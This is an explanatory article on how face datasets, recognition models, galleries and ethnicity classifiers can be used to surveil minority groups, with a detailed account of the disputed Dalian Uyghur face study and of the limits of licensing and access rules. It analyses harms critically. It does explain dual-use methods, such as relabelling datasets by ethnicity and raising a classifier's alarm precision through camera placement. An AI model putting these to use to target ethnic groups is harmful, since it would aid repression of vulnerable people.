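# Face datasets as tools for surveilling minorities and other groups, and the access and licensing rules that could limit this

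## What is a face dataset, and what does it mean to surveil a group?

A face dataset is a collection of images of faces, usually with labels such as name, age, gender and sometimes ethnic group. Researchers and companies build these datasets to develop and test software that recognises people or sorts them into categories. Police forces and border agencies also keep collections of faces so they can search them. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, which together held about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. They ranged in size from 54 images of four people to 50 million images.

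Labels can describe appearance as well as name and age. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, labels each image with forty yes-or-no attributes, including "attractive", "double chin", "narrow eyes" and "big lips". None of these is officially an ethnic label, but Raji and Fried count the last two among the dataset's racial characteristics.

### One photograph, three uses

In an invented example, a local newspaper photographs a swimming coach called Leyla at a prize-giving and posts the picture online with her name in the caption. A research group that collects captioned news photographs copies it.

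The group might put the picture in a training set, the images a model learns from. During training, the software compares Leyla's face with many others and gradually adjusts itself to get better at telling people apart. Once training ends, the model works without her picture and can be used on other people. Nobody can use the model alone to pick Leyla out of a crowd, because it comes with no list of people to look for.

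Or the group might keep the picture out of training and save it for a benchmark, a set of images used to measure and compare systems. A tester gives a finished system Leyla's picture and a second one, and checks whether it correctly reports a match. Her face then slightly influences which system scores highest, and so perhaps which one a police force buys.

The police force might also copy the picture into its gallery, the stored faces of known people that software compares with a new face. A gallery of people the police are looking for is usually called a watchlist. The police could then use a camera in a railway station to find Leyla herself.

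The effect of deleting a picture depends on where it is stored. If the police delete their only picture of Leyla, their next search cannot return her name. But if the research group deletes its picture of her after training a model, the model works exactly as before.

Real systems use separate collections in this way. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a Google model on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people. They tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public benchmark of about 13,000 images, where it correctly judged whether two images showed the same person for 99.63 percent of pairs. Anyone using such a model to search for people would still have to supply a gallery.

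### How software compares faces

Face recognition means matching a face to a particular person. In verification, the software compares one face with one other, such as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the photograph in the passport. In identification, it compares one face with many. Comparing raw pixels works badly, because two pictures of the same woman in different light may have less in common than pictures of two women in the same light. The software therefore first turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) gives "template" and "feature vector" as other names for an embedding.

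FaceNet's list has 128 numbers. One can think of them as coordinates, like latitude and longitude but with 128 directions instead of two, so that every photograph gets a place on a map. Training arranges the map. The software takes three pictures at a time, two of one person (call them *a* and *p*) and one of somebody else (*n*), and adjusts the model wherever this condition fails:

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

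Here f(a) is the embedding of picture *a*, and each side measures a squared distance on the map. The two pictures of one person must be closer to each other than either is to the picture of the stranger, by a margin of 0.2. Most random sets of three pictures meet this condition early in training, and the model then learns nothing more from them, so Schroff and colleagues picked hard sets, in which the stranger's face lay close to the first person's. A training set with few faces from some ethnic group presumably offers few such hard sets within that group.

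Once a model can map faces to embeddings, verification checks whether two embeddings are closer than a chosen threshold, and identification finds the nearest embeddings in the gallery. Software can also use these distances to sort photographs by person without needing anyone's name. None of this requires the model to have been trained on photographs of the people being compared. Labeled Faces in the Wild tests this by keeping everyone in a test portion out of the matching training portion. A model trained on American celebrities can therefore search a gallery of villagers in another country, though perhaps not as well.

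A looser threshold produces more false matches but misses fewer true ones, and a large gallery makes this trade-off worse. Suppose that one comparison in 100,000 between different people yields a false match. That rate hardly matters in verification, but against a watchlist of 10,000 people it produces about one false alarm for every ten passers-by who are not on it. The National Academies report that with today's best algorithms and a clear image, 99.9 percent of searches return the correct entry from a government database of 12 million identities. Raji and Fried cite eight London trials between 2016 and 2018 with a 96 percent rate of false identifications. Both figures can be right, partly because false matches add up across a large watchlist. A person facing the camera for an official photograph is also a much easier case than a street crowd, most of whom are not on any watchlist.

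Police searches of still images also leave room for human judgement. In an October 2025 test report, NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, describes a search as producing a list of candidates, where the operator can set both the list's length and the threshold for inclusion.

An ethnicity classifier assigns a face to an ethnic group without identifying the person, so it can run without a gallery of known faces. It does need a training set in which someone has labelled each face with a group, after deciding which groups exist and who belongs to them. DiveFace, a dataset for training less biased recognition software, uses three groups for all of humanity. People often use "facial recognition" to mean both classification and recognition, and the US Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) notes that the term has no universally accepted definition. A rule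 against "facial recognition" may or may not cover software that picks out members of a minority without identifying them.

### What counts as surveilling a group

Surveillance of a subpopulation means systematically watching people because they share a trait, such as ethnicity, religion, migration status or gender identity, or in a way that mainly affects people who share it. It does not require a stated intention to single them out. Because the definition depends on what happens to people, a dataset's contents are only limited evidence of surveillance. The Japanese Female Facial Expression database contains 213 pictures of ten Japanese women, rated for emotion. It covers a single group but appears unrelated to surveillance. Collections of Iranian and Indian faces also exist, and their existence alone does not prove ill intent.

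Some surveillance systems are built to find members of a particular ethnic group. An agency connects its cameras to an ethnicity classifier, which checks every passer-by and sends an alert when it assigns a face to that group. The best-known example is the software that flags Uyghur faces for police in China. Building such a classifier requires ethnic labels or a proxy for them, so the people who label faces play some part in creating it.

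Other systems use ordinary face recognition but run mainly on one group's faces. An agency might fill its gallery with photographs of asylum seekers, or of everyone registered as belonging to a religious minority. The images then need no ethnic label, because being in the gallery already identifies a person as a member of the group. A developer might also add thousands of the group's faces to the training set so that the model tells its members apart more reliably. Governments often already hold many such photographs, collected for other purposes. Raji and Fried note that a face recognition test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on the State Department's archive of Mexican visa photographs. NIST used the photographs as a benchmark, but an agency could make a watchlist from the same kind of one-nationality collection held by a visa office.

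Operators can also surveil a group by using a general system more often on its members. For example, a city might load recognition software with a gallery of wanted people of every background, then put most of the cameras around mosques, or its officers might mostly stop and scan young men who look foreign. This is probably the hardest form to detect from outside, because the evidence is not in the training set or the gallery but in records of where the cameras stood and whom the officers scanned. Leaving ethnic labels out of a dataset does nothing to prevent it, though a licence that forbids police use might, if users complied.

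Agencies can combine these forms of surveillance, but the distinctions matter because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

### From photo sessions to the scraped web

Police work was part of face recognition from the beginning. In 1964 Woodrow Bledsoe made the first attempt at computer face recognition with a book of mugshots, money from an undisclosed intelligence agency and a machine that processed about 40 pictures an hour. For the next three decades researchers mostly photographed their own subjects. Most of the resulting databases held fewer than 50 people, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, a history of the programme that changed this. Papers reported better than 95 percent correct recognition on these databases, but nobody could compare the results.

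FERET began in 1993 under the US Defense Department's counterdrug technology office, which wanted tools for security, intelligence and law enforcement personnel. By 1998 it had cost over $6.5 million. Part of the money paid for 15 photography sessions, which yielded 14,126 images of 1,199 people. The tests involved searching a gallery of 316 people in 1994 and one of 817 the following year. NIST later took over distribution. Groups outside the programme had to ask for the part of the dataset meant for development, and more than 100 received it. The US government's catalogue entry, NIST's *Color FERET Database*, gives the access level as "restricted public". Papers from this period often recorded that the people photographed had consented, and some datasets were shipped on hard drives, which must have limited the number of copies.

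Labeled Faces in the Wild is a 2007 dataset of 13,233 images of 5,749 people, which Huang, Ramesh and colleagues collected from online news articles (*Labeled Faces in the Wild*). They had a good scientific reason to use existing photographs. Laboratory photographs lack the variety of everyday ones, and an experimenter who tries to recreate that variety has to decide details such as what percentage of subjects should have beards. But they did not ask the people pictured. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues later documented the dataset in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) and found no consent from those people and no licence, only a request to cite the report. Anyone could download the full dataset as a 173-megabyte file from its website, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*.

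The images were originally labelled with names but not race. By 2014 researchers at Michigan State University had added race labels for a study of how software can estimate age, gender and race from a face. Three crowd workers labelled each image, and the resulting labels were 83.5 percent White, 8.5 percent Black and 8 percent Asian. A derivative is a dataset or model that someone makes from an earlier dataset. In this case, a benchmark for telling individuals apart became material for software that sorts people by race, without any action by the benchmark's creators.

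Face datasets then became much larger. In 2014 Facebook researchers trained a recognition model, DeepFace, on four million images from the company's own users, and it came close to human performance on Labeled Faces in the Wild. University researchers had no such store of faces, so they scraped them from the internet. CASIA-WebFace contains 494,414 images of 10,575 people, and MegaFace has about 4.75 million faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In Raji and Fried's survey, the average dataset from 1996 to 2007 has about 11,000 images, and the average after 2014 has 2.6 million.

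### Who makes datasets, who takes them, and on what terms

University laboratories and company research groups create most face datasets. Government agencies make some large sets and fund others. *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* (Harvey, 2021) describes a University of Colorado dataset that US intelligence and military bodies paid for. Researchers photographed over 1,700 students and staff through an office window with an 800-millimetre lens.

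A larger group downloads the data. Harvey traced these users by reading research papers that cite a dataset and checking whether the work would have required the images. For MegaFace he lists Google, Samsung and the Chinese surveillance company SenseTime, among many others. His method finds users who publish, but police forces seldom do. A public records request by a *New York Times* reporter showed that the Turkish and Danish police had also used MegaFace.

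A creator's distribution policy is the set of rules and habits that govern how a dataset reaches other people and what happens to it afterwards. The licence states what recipients may do with the images, and access rules determine who can get them. Labeled Faces in the Wild was open to everybody, while other creators release data only to people who make a formal request and promise to follow the terms. Columbia University's PubFig dataset provides web links instead of image files, for copyright reasons, and its creators accept that the links will gradually stop working. NIST has run some tests on its own system without releasing the images. Access can also differ within one dataset. An Iranian face database included women but barred public distribution of their pictures.

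Tracking a dataset means knowing who has copies and what they have made from them, and withdrawing it means ceasing to distribute it. Creators tend to give both little thought at release, when they would be easiest to arrange. Gebru and colleagues proposed that creators answer a list of questions in writing before they distribute a dataset, including who will maintain it, whether old versions will stay available and what it should not be used for. In their worked example, Labeled Faces in the Wild, they answer that the dataset should not be used for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement, but no licence makes that answer binding. They also concede that creators cannot foresee every misuse.

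Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers and found that creators have no good way to track the use of a dataset or its derivatives with existing infrastructure. Two withdrawn datasets, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, stayed in use through copies and derivatives. A creator who kept no list of recipients cannot write to tell them that the dataset has been withdrawn.

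## How can a face dataset be used to pick out members of one group?

A collection of face images can help an agency find members of a particular group in four ways. It can supply labelled examples for training an ethnicity classifier. It can supply extra training faces, so that recognition software tells the group's members apart more reliably. If the people in it belong to the group, it can serve as the gallery, the set of known faces that the software searches for a match. And if it has no ethnic labels, somebody can add them years after its release and use it to train a classifier. These uses need different data, usually from different holders, and a creator's rules can affect each use only at certain moments.

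### Training an ethnicity classifier

To train an ethnicity classifier, a developer gives the software photographs that people have already sorted into groups. The software guesses a group for each face, compares the guess with the human label and adjusts itself to make fewer mistakes. The photographs must include people outside the group so that the software can learn how the two sets differ. Names are unnecessary, and one picture of each person can be enough. Mozur, who described the Chinese police's use of such software in the *New York Times* in April 2019, wrote that engineers would train it on thousands of labelled images of both Uyghurs and non-Uyghurs.

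In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, an expert report for an unofficial tribunal, Healy (2021) points out that companies often market ethnicity detection as an extension of face recognition, although it has to be developed separately. Healy thinks a Uyghur detector would need a hand-picked dataset of thousands of Uyghur faces, which would probably take thousands of hours to assemble.

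A face recognition model may need little change to classify people by ethnicity. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), a study of fairness in face recognition, left a finished recognition model unchanged and trained only a small added part to sort faces into four ethnic groups. The embeddings of a model built to tell individuals apart evidently contain much of what a classifier needs, presumably because the features that distinguish people also differ on average between groups. Training the added part still required ethnic labels, but general AI models that can classify faces without a special dataset may make such labels less necessary.

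University and company researchers hold many of the labelled collections that outsiders can obtain, and they often made them to test whether software treats groups equally. A government may not need these collections, because it may already have photographs and labels of its own. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* describes a student whose Chinese identity card gives her ethnic group, so the office that issues such cards has both. Brazil's electoral court holds official portraits of election candidates and the race or colour that each candidate declared. Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, used these portraits and declarations to build a face recognition benchmark.

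A dataset creator can help prevent this use by not labeling faces by ethnic group, or by restricting who may have the labels. Neither step affects a classifier that someone has already trained.

### What an ethnic label records

Most ethnic labels in face datasets record an annotator's judgment from a picture. The annotator applies some rule, usually unwritten, about who looks Asian or Black, and a classifier trained on the labels learns to apply the same rule.

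Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether different datasets assign race by the same rule. They took four datasets from fairness research, all with categories for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the other three. One classifier's accuracy fell from 90 percent on its own dataset to an average of 72 percent on the others, and another's fell from 86 to 81 percent. To check whether this was simply because the datasets contained different sorts of faces, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. These classifiers mostly agreed with one another better than classifiers from different datasets did, despite being trained on far fewer pictures, which suggests that the datasets' annotators disagreed about race.

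Khan and Fu also collected photographs of eight ethnic groups and measured how much the four classifiers agreed on the race of the people in each group, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The score was 0.96 for Koreans, 0.58 for Ethiopians and 0.35 for the Balochi of western South Asia. The classifiers agreed more about people who fit a stereotype than about people who do not. These figures are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 pictures, but the gap is very wide.

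Human judges have the same trouble. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) had two people label 648 images by race or ethnicity, and the two scored 0.654 on a similar scale. They often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) argues that no classifier could reliably separate the Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces in its sample because they look alike. But those faces were synthetic, so they had no true labels to check against.

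Even a perfect reading of appearance would not always give a person's ethnicity. Brazil's census category *parda*, which has no direct equivalent in American or European schemes, is based on appearance and social perception, not descent. Diano and colleagues warn that electoral quotas and public funding may affect which category a candidate declares. In *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of drivers on an online platform, economists guessed ethnicity from names and then checked profile photographs. After checking the photographs, they moved 2.5 percent of the drivers with French names and 5 percent of those with Arabic names into a Sub-Saharan African category.

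A classifier finds people who match its annotators' idea of how a group looks. It will tend to miss members who don't look typical of the group and to flag outsiders who do. It can still be useful to the police, because separating two groups that differ visibly on average is easier than sorting people from all over the world. Mozur notes that Uyghurs often look distinct from China's Han majority.

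### How many alarms are right?

Three measures describe how a classifier performs on a crowd:

sensitivity = group members flagged ÷ all group members

false positive rate = non-members flagged ÷ all non-members

precision = group members flagged ÷ everyone flagged

An officer who receives an alarm needs to know the precision, the chance that the alarm is right. Precision depends on how common the group is among the people passing the camera, a factor unrelated to the software.

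If 1,000,000 people walk past and 1 percent of them belong to the group, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90 percent flags 9,000 of the 10,000 members. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 other people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who belong to the group, is 9,000 ÷ 58,500, or about 15 percent.

A seller could truthfully describe this classifier as 95 percent accurate, because it sorts 949,500 of the million people correctly. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate. A single accuracy figure, such as the 78 percent for a dataset from the Chinese city of Dalian, therefore does not show how many of the alarms on a street would be correct.

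Now run the same software where the group makes up 45 percent of passers-by. It flags 405,000 members and 27,500 others, and about 94 percent of its alarms are right. Shawan, the Xinjiang county that ChinaFile investigated, falls in between. It has about 200,000 inhabitants, of whom 9,500 are Uyghurs. If passers-by there matched the population, about 47 percent of alarms would be right. The general formula, with *p* for the group's share of the crowd, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate, is:

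precision = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

An agency can raise precision by pointing cameras at places where the group gathers, which increases *p*. It can also raise the score needed to trigger an alarm, which lowers *f* but makes the software miss more members. In the example with a 1 percent group, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for half the alarms to be right, even if sensitivity stayed at 90 percent.

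Real figures are seldom complete enough for this calculation. Mozur describes a database from the city of Sanmenxia in which police software attempted more than 500,000 identifications in about a month and flagged someone as Uyghur 2,834 times. A false positive rate of 5 percent would have produced around 25,000 false flags, so the software must have been stricter or more accurate than the software in the example. But a false positive rate of just under 0.6 percent could have produced all 2,834 flags even if no Uyghur had passed a camera, so the count alone does not show how many flags were correct.

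### Improving recognition of individuals in the group

An agency that wants to follow particular people needs face recognition, and a face dataset can help by providing images to train the model. The developer needs several pictures of each person, sorted by identity. Training does not require ethnic labels, but someone who wants to add faces from a group must know which faces belong to it.

If a model was trained on few faces from a group, it may place the embeddings of different members too close together, which produces false matches, or place the embeddings of two pictures of one member too far apart, which produces missed matches. To reduce these gaps in accuracy between groups, researchers have built training sets with similar numbers from each group. One such set, used in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), has over 1.3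 million images of more than 28,000 people in four ethnic groups.

Balanced training seems to spread errors more evenly. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports on a model trained with demographically balanced artificial faces, and uses a ratio to measure how unequally missed matches fell on different racial groups, with 1.0 meaning perfect equality. The model averaged 1.097 over five benchmarks, against 1.531 for a model trained on another synthetic dataset, but it was also less accurate overall. Misses can therefore become more equal partly because a model does worse on the groups that were previously best served, so the ratio alone does not prove that minorities became easier to recognise.

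How much an agency would gain from extra training faces also depends on its cameras. Diano and colleagues matched frames from politicians' videos against 70,861 official portraits, using a model trained on a very large collection of web faces. The model ranked the right person first for 99.97 percent of clear frames and 98.97 percent of moderately difficult ones, with little difference between racial groups. For blurred, covered or sideways faces, accuracy fell to 19.10 percent and differed widely between groups, with the highest accuracy for white politicians. They tested only one model, but the result suggests that extra training faces matter most for the poor images that street cameras often produce.

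Universities, governments, photo-sharing sites and social media companies hold suitable pictures. A dataset's creator can choose which faces to collect, or write a licence that covers trained models as well as images, but must do so before anyone trains a model on the dataset. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. A person who downloads such a model doesn't need to request the photographs, and nothing about the model identifies it as a tool for watching one group.

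### Using a list of members as the gallery

A gallery needs far fewer pictures than a training set, and one good photograph of each person may be enough, but the photographs must show the right people and lead to a name or file. Governments usually hold these galleries. Mozur reports that one Chinese national database stores the face of every Uyghur who leaves Xinjiang, according to two people with knowledge of the systems. The system that officials planned for Shawan would start from identity-card photographs and check faces against up to 300,000 targeted people in 0.8 seconds. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) report in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that immigration agents in the United States have an app called Mobile Fortify, which checks a stranger's face against several government databases.

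Most research datasets would make poor galleries because they show celebrities or volunteers whom the agency is not looking for. A collection of named activists or journalists would be more useful to it, but the creator could leave out the names or refuse to give copies to police. Neither choice affects a gallery that a state fills from its own records.

Once the gallery is large, false matches become hard to avoid. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, give the standard formula for the chance that a person who is not in the gallery will match at least one person who is:

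P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Here *q* is the chance of a false match in a single comparison and *N* is the number of people in the gallery. The expression in brackets is the chance that one comparison produces no false match, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that none of the *N* comparisons does. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of 100,000 people, the chance of at least one false match is P = 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or about 63 percent.

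False matches are more likely between people of the same demographic group, but the formula treats comparisons as independent and gives every pair of people the same error rate. Suppose the rate is 1 in 100,000 between two members of a minority, and 1 in a million between a member and an outsider. If all 100,000 people in the gallery belong to the minority, an unlisted member still has a 63 percent chance of a false match, but an outsider's chance is under 10 percent. Whoever chooses the people in the gallery can therefore make false matches more likely for one group than for others.

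Drozdowski and colleagues call this the watchlist imbalance effect, and tested it on men and women using photographs of about 13,000 people. False matches between two women were almost four times as common as those between two men, and false matches between a man and a woman were about a tenth as common as those within either sex. Women therefore had more false matches when the gallery was evenly mixed. But when the gallery was large and 90 percent male, men had more, even though the software was better at telling men apart. The formula somewhat overestimated the number of false matches but closely predicted the gap between the sexes. The experiment did not cover ethnicity. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) raises the same concern about police galleries drawn mostly from one group.

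A bigger gallery also contains closer lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a test with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the gallery grew by the same factor. A search for the closest face, with no minimum similarity score, always returns someone. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) cautions that the similarity score alone does not reliably show whether the person in the search image is in the gallery. It adds that in documented false arrests, the arrested person has consistently belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the search image.

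### Adding ethnic labels to an existing dataset

Ethnic labels can be added later to a dataset that lacks them, as happened with Labeled Faces in the Wild. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of three well-known datasets and found that seven added labels, including three that added race or ethnicity. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (2026), a survey of what software can infer from the area around the eyes, notes that many databases used in ethnicity research began as face recognition databases. It also notes that there is no standard list of ethnicities, so each new set of labels may use its own categories.

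Relabelling an existing dataset can be quick. For *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (2021), researchers labelled 11,654 people from two existing datasets by physical features associated with race. Labelling each person took 10 to 20 seconds, and the whole job took 12 days. That is far less than the thousands of hours in Healy's estimate, partly because others had already collected the photographs. But relabelling helps only if the old dataset contains enough members of the group, and a collection of film stars, for example, may include very few Uyghurs.

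Researchers have labelled faces by ethnicity both to address bias and to classify people by ethnicity. DiveFace, created to reduce bias, labels pictures of 24,000 people from MegaFace. *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019), by the same researchers, acknowledges that DiveFace's three ethnic categories are crude, given that the world has more than 5,000 ethnic groups. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) adds ethnicity labels to 16,256 pictures, more than half of an existing dataset, to test fairness. *DeepEthnic* (2019) aimed to classify faces by ethnicity, using pictures from ten face recognition databases, including Labeled Faces in the Wild, sorted by hand into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian.

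Software can now do most of the labelling. Girrbach and colleagues used general image-and-language models to label a sample of people in LAION-400M, a public list of links to 400 million captioned web images. They trained a classifier on the results and used it to label nearly 200 million pictured people by apparent gender and race or ethnicity. They were studying where the biases of image models come from, and found that the data linked people who look Black or Middle Eastern with crime more often than expected. They are considering sharing the labels and classifier only on request. This would prevent casual reuse of their work, but anyone with similar models and enough computing power could label the same public images.

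A dataset's original creator can use the licence to forbid new ethnic labels, and a person who adds labels can keep them private or choose who receives them. Neither can easily detect someone who labels a downloaded copy and publishes nothing.

The same labels can be used for fairness research and for surveillance. Khan and Fu trained working race classifiers on four fairness datasets, including Racial Faces in the Wild, using the labels already attached to the faces. Clare Garvie, a privacy researcher at Georgetown Law, predicted in remarks quoted by Fox News that if people build software to classify an ethnicity, someone will use it for repression. This could happen even if nearly everyone who downloads the labels has good intentions. Some labels are much more dangerous than others, though. A broad category such as "Asian" would not by itself let police separate Uyghurs from Han Chinese.

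### Why accuracy and error can both cause harm

False alarms harm people whom the agency had no reason to stop. With an ethnicity classifier, many of these people are outsiders who resemble the group, while with a gallery full of one group's faces, they are mostly group members who are not on the list. False alarms can outnumber correct matches. Raji and Fried cite a 2019 finding that 81 percent of the suspects the London police's tool flagged were the wrong people.

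Human checks do not always catch such mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, says inspectors found that the police algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence. Better training data might well have prevented some of the false matches.

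More accurate face recognition harms people whom an agency should never have listed, because it identifies them more reliably. ChinaFile describes the case of Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington who belonged to the Hui, a Chinese Muslim minority. Police in Xinjiang detained her after she used a virtual private network to reach websites such as her university email. They held her for months and then confined her to her home area. In 2019 she scanned her identity card at a shopping-centre checkpoint outside that area and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. The system had identified her correctly. She could pass as Han, so an ethnicity classifier might well have missed her, but her card and police record revealed who she was.

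Angelina Wang, a researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that police could still use face recognition in racist ways even if it worked equally well for every skin tone (openparliament.ca, 2022). Whether greater accuracy helps a group therefore depends on what happens to the people whom the software identifies correctly. If a gallery contains robbery suspects, fewer errors mean fewer arrests of innocent people. But greater accuracy also helps police catch people who are in a gallery only because they belong to a minority.

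A repressive agency may also be able to tolerate many errors. The software in Sanmenxia stored a picture with each flag so officers could check it. Xinjiang hired about 90,000 police assistants in early 2017, some of whom stopped people to inspect their identity cards and phones. With that many people to check alarms, a system may be good enough even if only 15 percent of its alarms are correct. People under surveillance also don't know how often the cameras fail. Zhou had already begun staying at home all the time before the incident at the shopping centre.

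## How were Uyghur faces collected, studied and used by police in China?

Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of about 11 million, whose home region is Xinjiang in northwestern China. Activists and UN experts estimate that the authorities have held at least a million Muslims in camps there, which the government calls training centres. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of severe repression that amounts to crimes against humanity. In the same period, academics published research on how software could recognise Uyghurs from photographs, and police forces across China asked for cameras that could do so. The research and the police requests are both well documented, but it is much less clear whether the research was used to develop the cameras.

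### The Dalian photographs

In August 2018, a data-mining journal owned by the publisher Wiley put online *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a paper about telling three Chinese minorities apart by their faces. The researchers built their own dataset of the faces of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, a technology university for ethnic minorities: 100 Uyghurs, 100 Tibetans and 100 members of China's Korean minority. The students were 18 to 22 years old and faced the camera in good light. Wanquan Liu, a co-author, worked at Curtin University in Western Australia.

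The researchers began with a method from ordinary face recognition, which approximates a new face as a mixture of a few stored faces and then checks whose faces were used. It failed to sort the students by ethnicity when it used the whole face. They suspected that members of a group resemble each other only in certain parts of the face, so they looked for those parts.

Software first marked landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the eyes. The distance between any two landmarks was a possible clue to the person's group. A face with 70 landmarks has 2,415 such distances, too many to be useful, so a second program kept those that best indicated group membership and provided the least redundant information. The researchers used these to construct three T-shaped regions of the face. Classification using the best region, which covers the eyes, nose and mouth, was correct 78 percent of the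 time. Guessing among three groups of equal size would be correct 33 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tested the T regions on a standard set of faces from the Olivetti Research Laboratory and found that they did not help to recognise individuals. The method gave some information about which group a student belonged to, but very little about the student's identity.

The Chinese government funded the research. IPVM, an American research and news organisation that covers the surveillance industry, found only one specific use for the results in the paper, which was that they might help anthropologists study how facial features evolved. But Needham, reporting for Reuters in 2021, quotes another passage about the "great application potential" of face recognition at borders, at customs and in police work. Papers in this field often contain a sentence like that, so it is weak evidence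 that the researchers were working for the police, though it shows they knew these agencies might be interested.

### The dispute over the paper

The paper drew little attention until May 2019, when Os Keyes, a graduate student in computer science, posted it on Twitter. Curtin said it was reviewing its procedure for approving research. Later that year, the Australian television programme *Four Corners* reported concerns that the Uyghur students had not consented. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, started pressing Wiley to retract the paper, and later gave IPVM much of the correspondence used in its *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*.

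Wiley defended the paper in November 2019, arguing that it concerned a technology and not any application of it. Wiley also argued that research on other groups enriched the field, because developers had designed face recognition around mostly white faces.

The second argument would be a fair defence of research that made face recognition more accurate for Uyghurs, but this paper did not do that. If a passport gate keeps rejecting a Uyghur traveller because the software was trained on few faces like hers, adding more Uyghur faces to the training set may help her. A method for identifying her as Uyghur does not. As IPVM pointed out, the paper was about recognising ethnicity, and it reported that its T regions were unsuitable for general face recognition.

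Moreau objected to the first argument too. He used the term "moral disengagement" for the view that technology is neutral and that only bad people do bad things with it. He told IPVM that computer scientists had been "playing with fire in an arsenal". He asked whether anybody needs models that track groups as vulnerable as Tibetans and Uyghurs, and said that "certain types of research from China" should be blocked. If he is right, the Dalian study would have been wrong even if all 300 students had understood it and willingly signed consent forms.

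Curtin investigated the narrower matter of consent and found, in a letter of August 2021, that Liu had breached the Australian research code by neither obtaining informed consent nor seeking the required ethics approval. It asked Wiley to retract the paper and remove Curtin's name from it immediately. Liu had refused to answer some of the allegations, fallen ill during the investigation and then resigned. By May 2021 he was a professor at Sun Yat-sen University in China.

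IPVM also obtained two documents that the authors had sent to Wiley. The consent form was undated and unsigned, and it described the research as non-commercial without telling the students that its purpose was to identify ethnic groups. The approval letter from Dalian Minzu University was dated two months after the authors submitted the paper. Even a complete consent form could not establish whether a Uyghur student at a Chinese state university would have felt free to refuse.

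Wiley's next notice, published in January 2022 under the paper's own title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), left most of this out. In it, Wiley announced that it had removed Liu's Curtin affiliation and added that the authors "did receive ethics and consent approval from Dalian Minzu University". This doesn't strictly contradict Curtin's finding, since a university can approve a study late and on the basis of a form that gives students almost no information. But someone who read only the notice would probably conclude that somebody had checked the study's ethics and found them in order.

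By then the journal had already attached a warning to the paper for a different reason. Its *Expression of Concern* (2020) was about when the photographs were taken. The authors had told the journal that they were taken in 2014, but images from the same dataset had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper and in a 2018 article that gave 2012 as the year of collection. The paper's first figure also seemed to be the same as the first figure of the 2018 article, without citation or permission. In March 2024 Wiley added a 2012 master's thesis to the evidence in its *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024). The thesis contained at least one similar facial image, and its author thanked the paper's corresponding author for his guidance.

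Some of the photographs were published four years before the date given for taking them, so either the authors gave the wrong year or the dataset mixes pictures from several years. They have not explained which. The date also matters for consent, because if some of the students were photographed by 2010, they could hardly have agreed, except in the most general terms, to a study that appeared in 2018. Neither the original warning nor the correction mentions consent or the purpose of the research.

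Wiley told IPVM in 2021 that it was reviewing the matter again. Its latest notice seems to be the March 2024 correction, and the paper appears to remain in the journal, unretracted, with a warning about dates.

The IEEE, an engineering society that publishes a large share of computing research, was stricter with a separate study based on the same faces. It retracted the study because someone had deleted the face database and the researchers did not respond on whether the people in it had consented. The other publisher also got no reply from researchers about the photographs, but did not treat that as sufficient reason to retract. The deletion also made the dispute harder to resolve, because outsiders can no longer check the original collection for dates. Other people may have kept copies.

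### What other researchers thought

In 2020 *Nature* asked 480 researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI about the ethics of their field. According to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, 71 percent said biometric studies of vulnerable populations are or may be unethical. About one in four thought such studies acceptable if the people studied consented.

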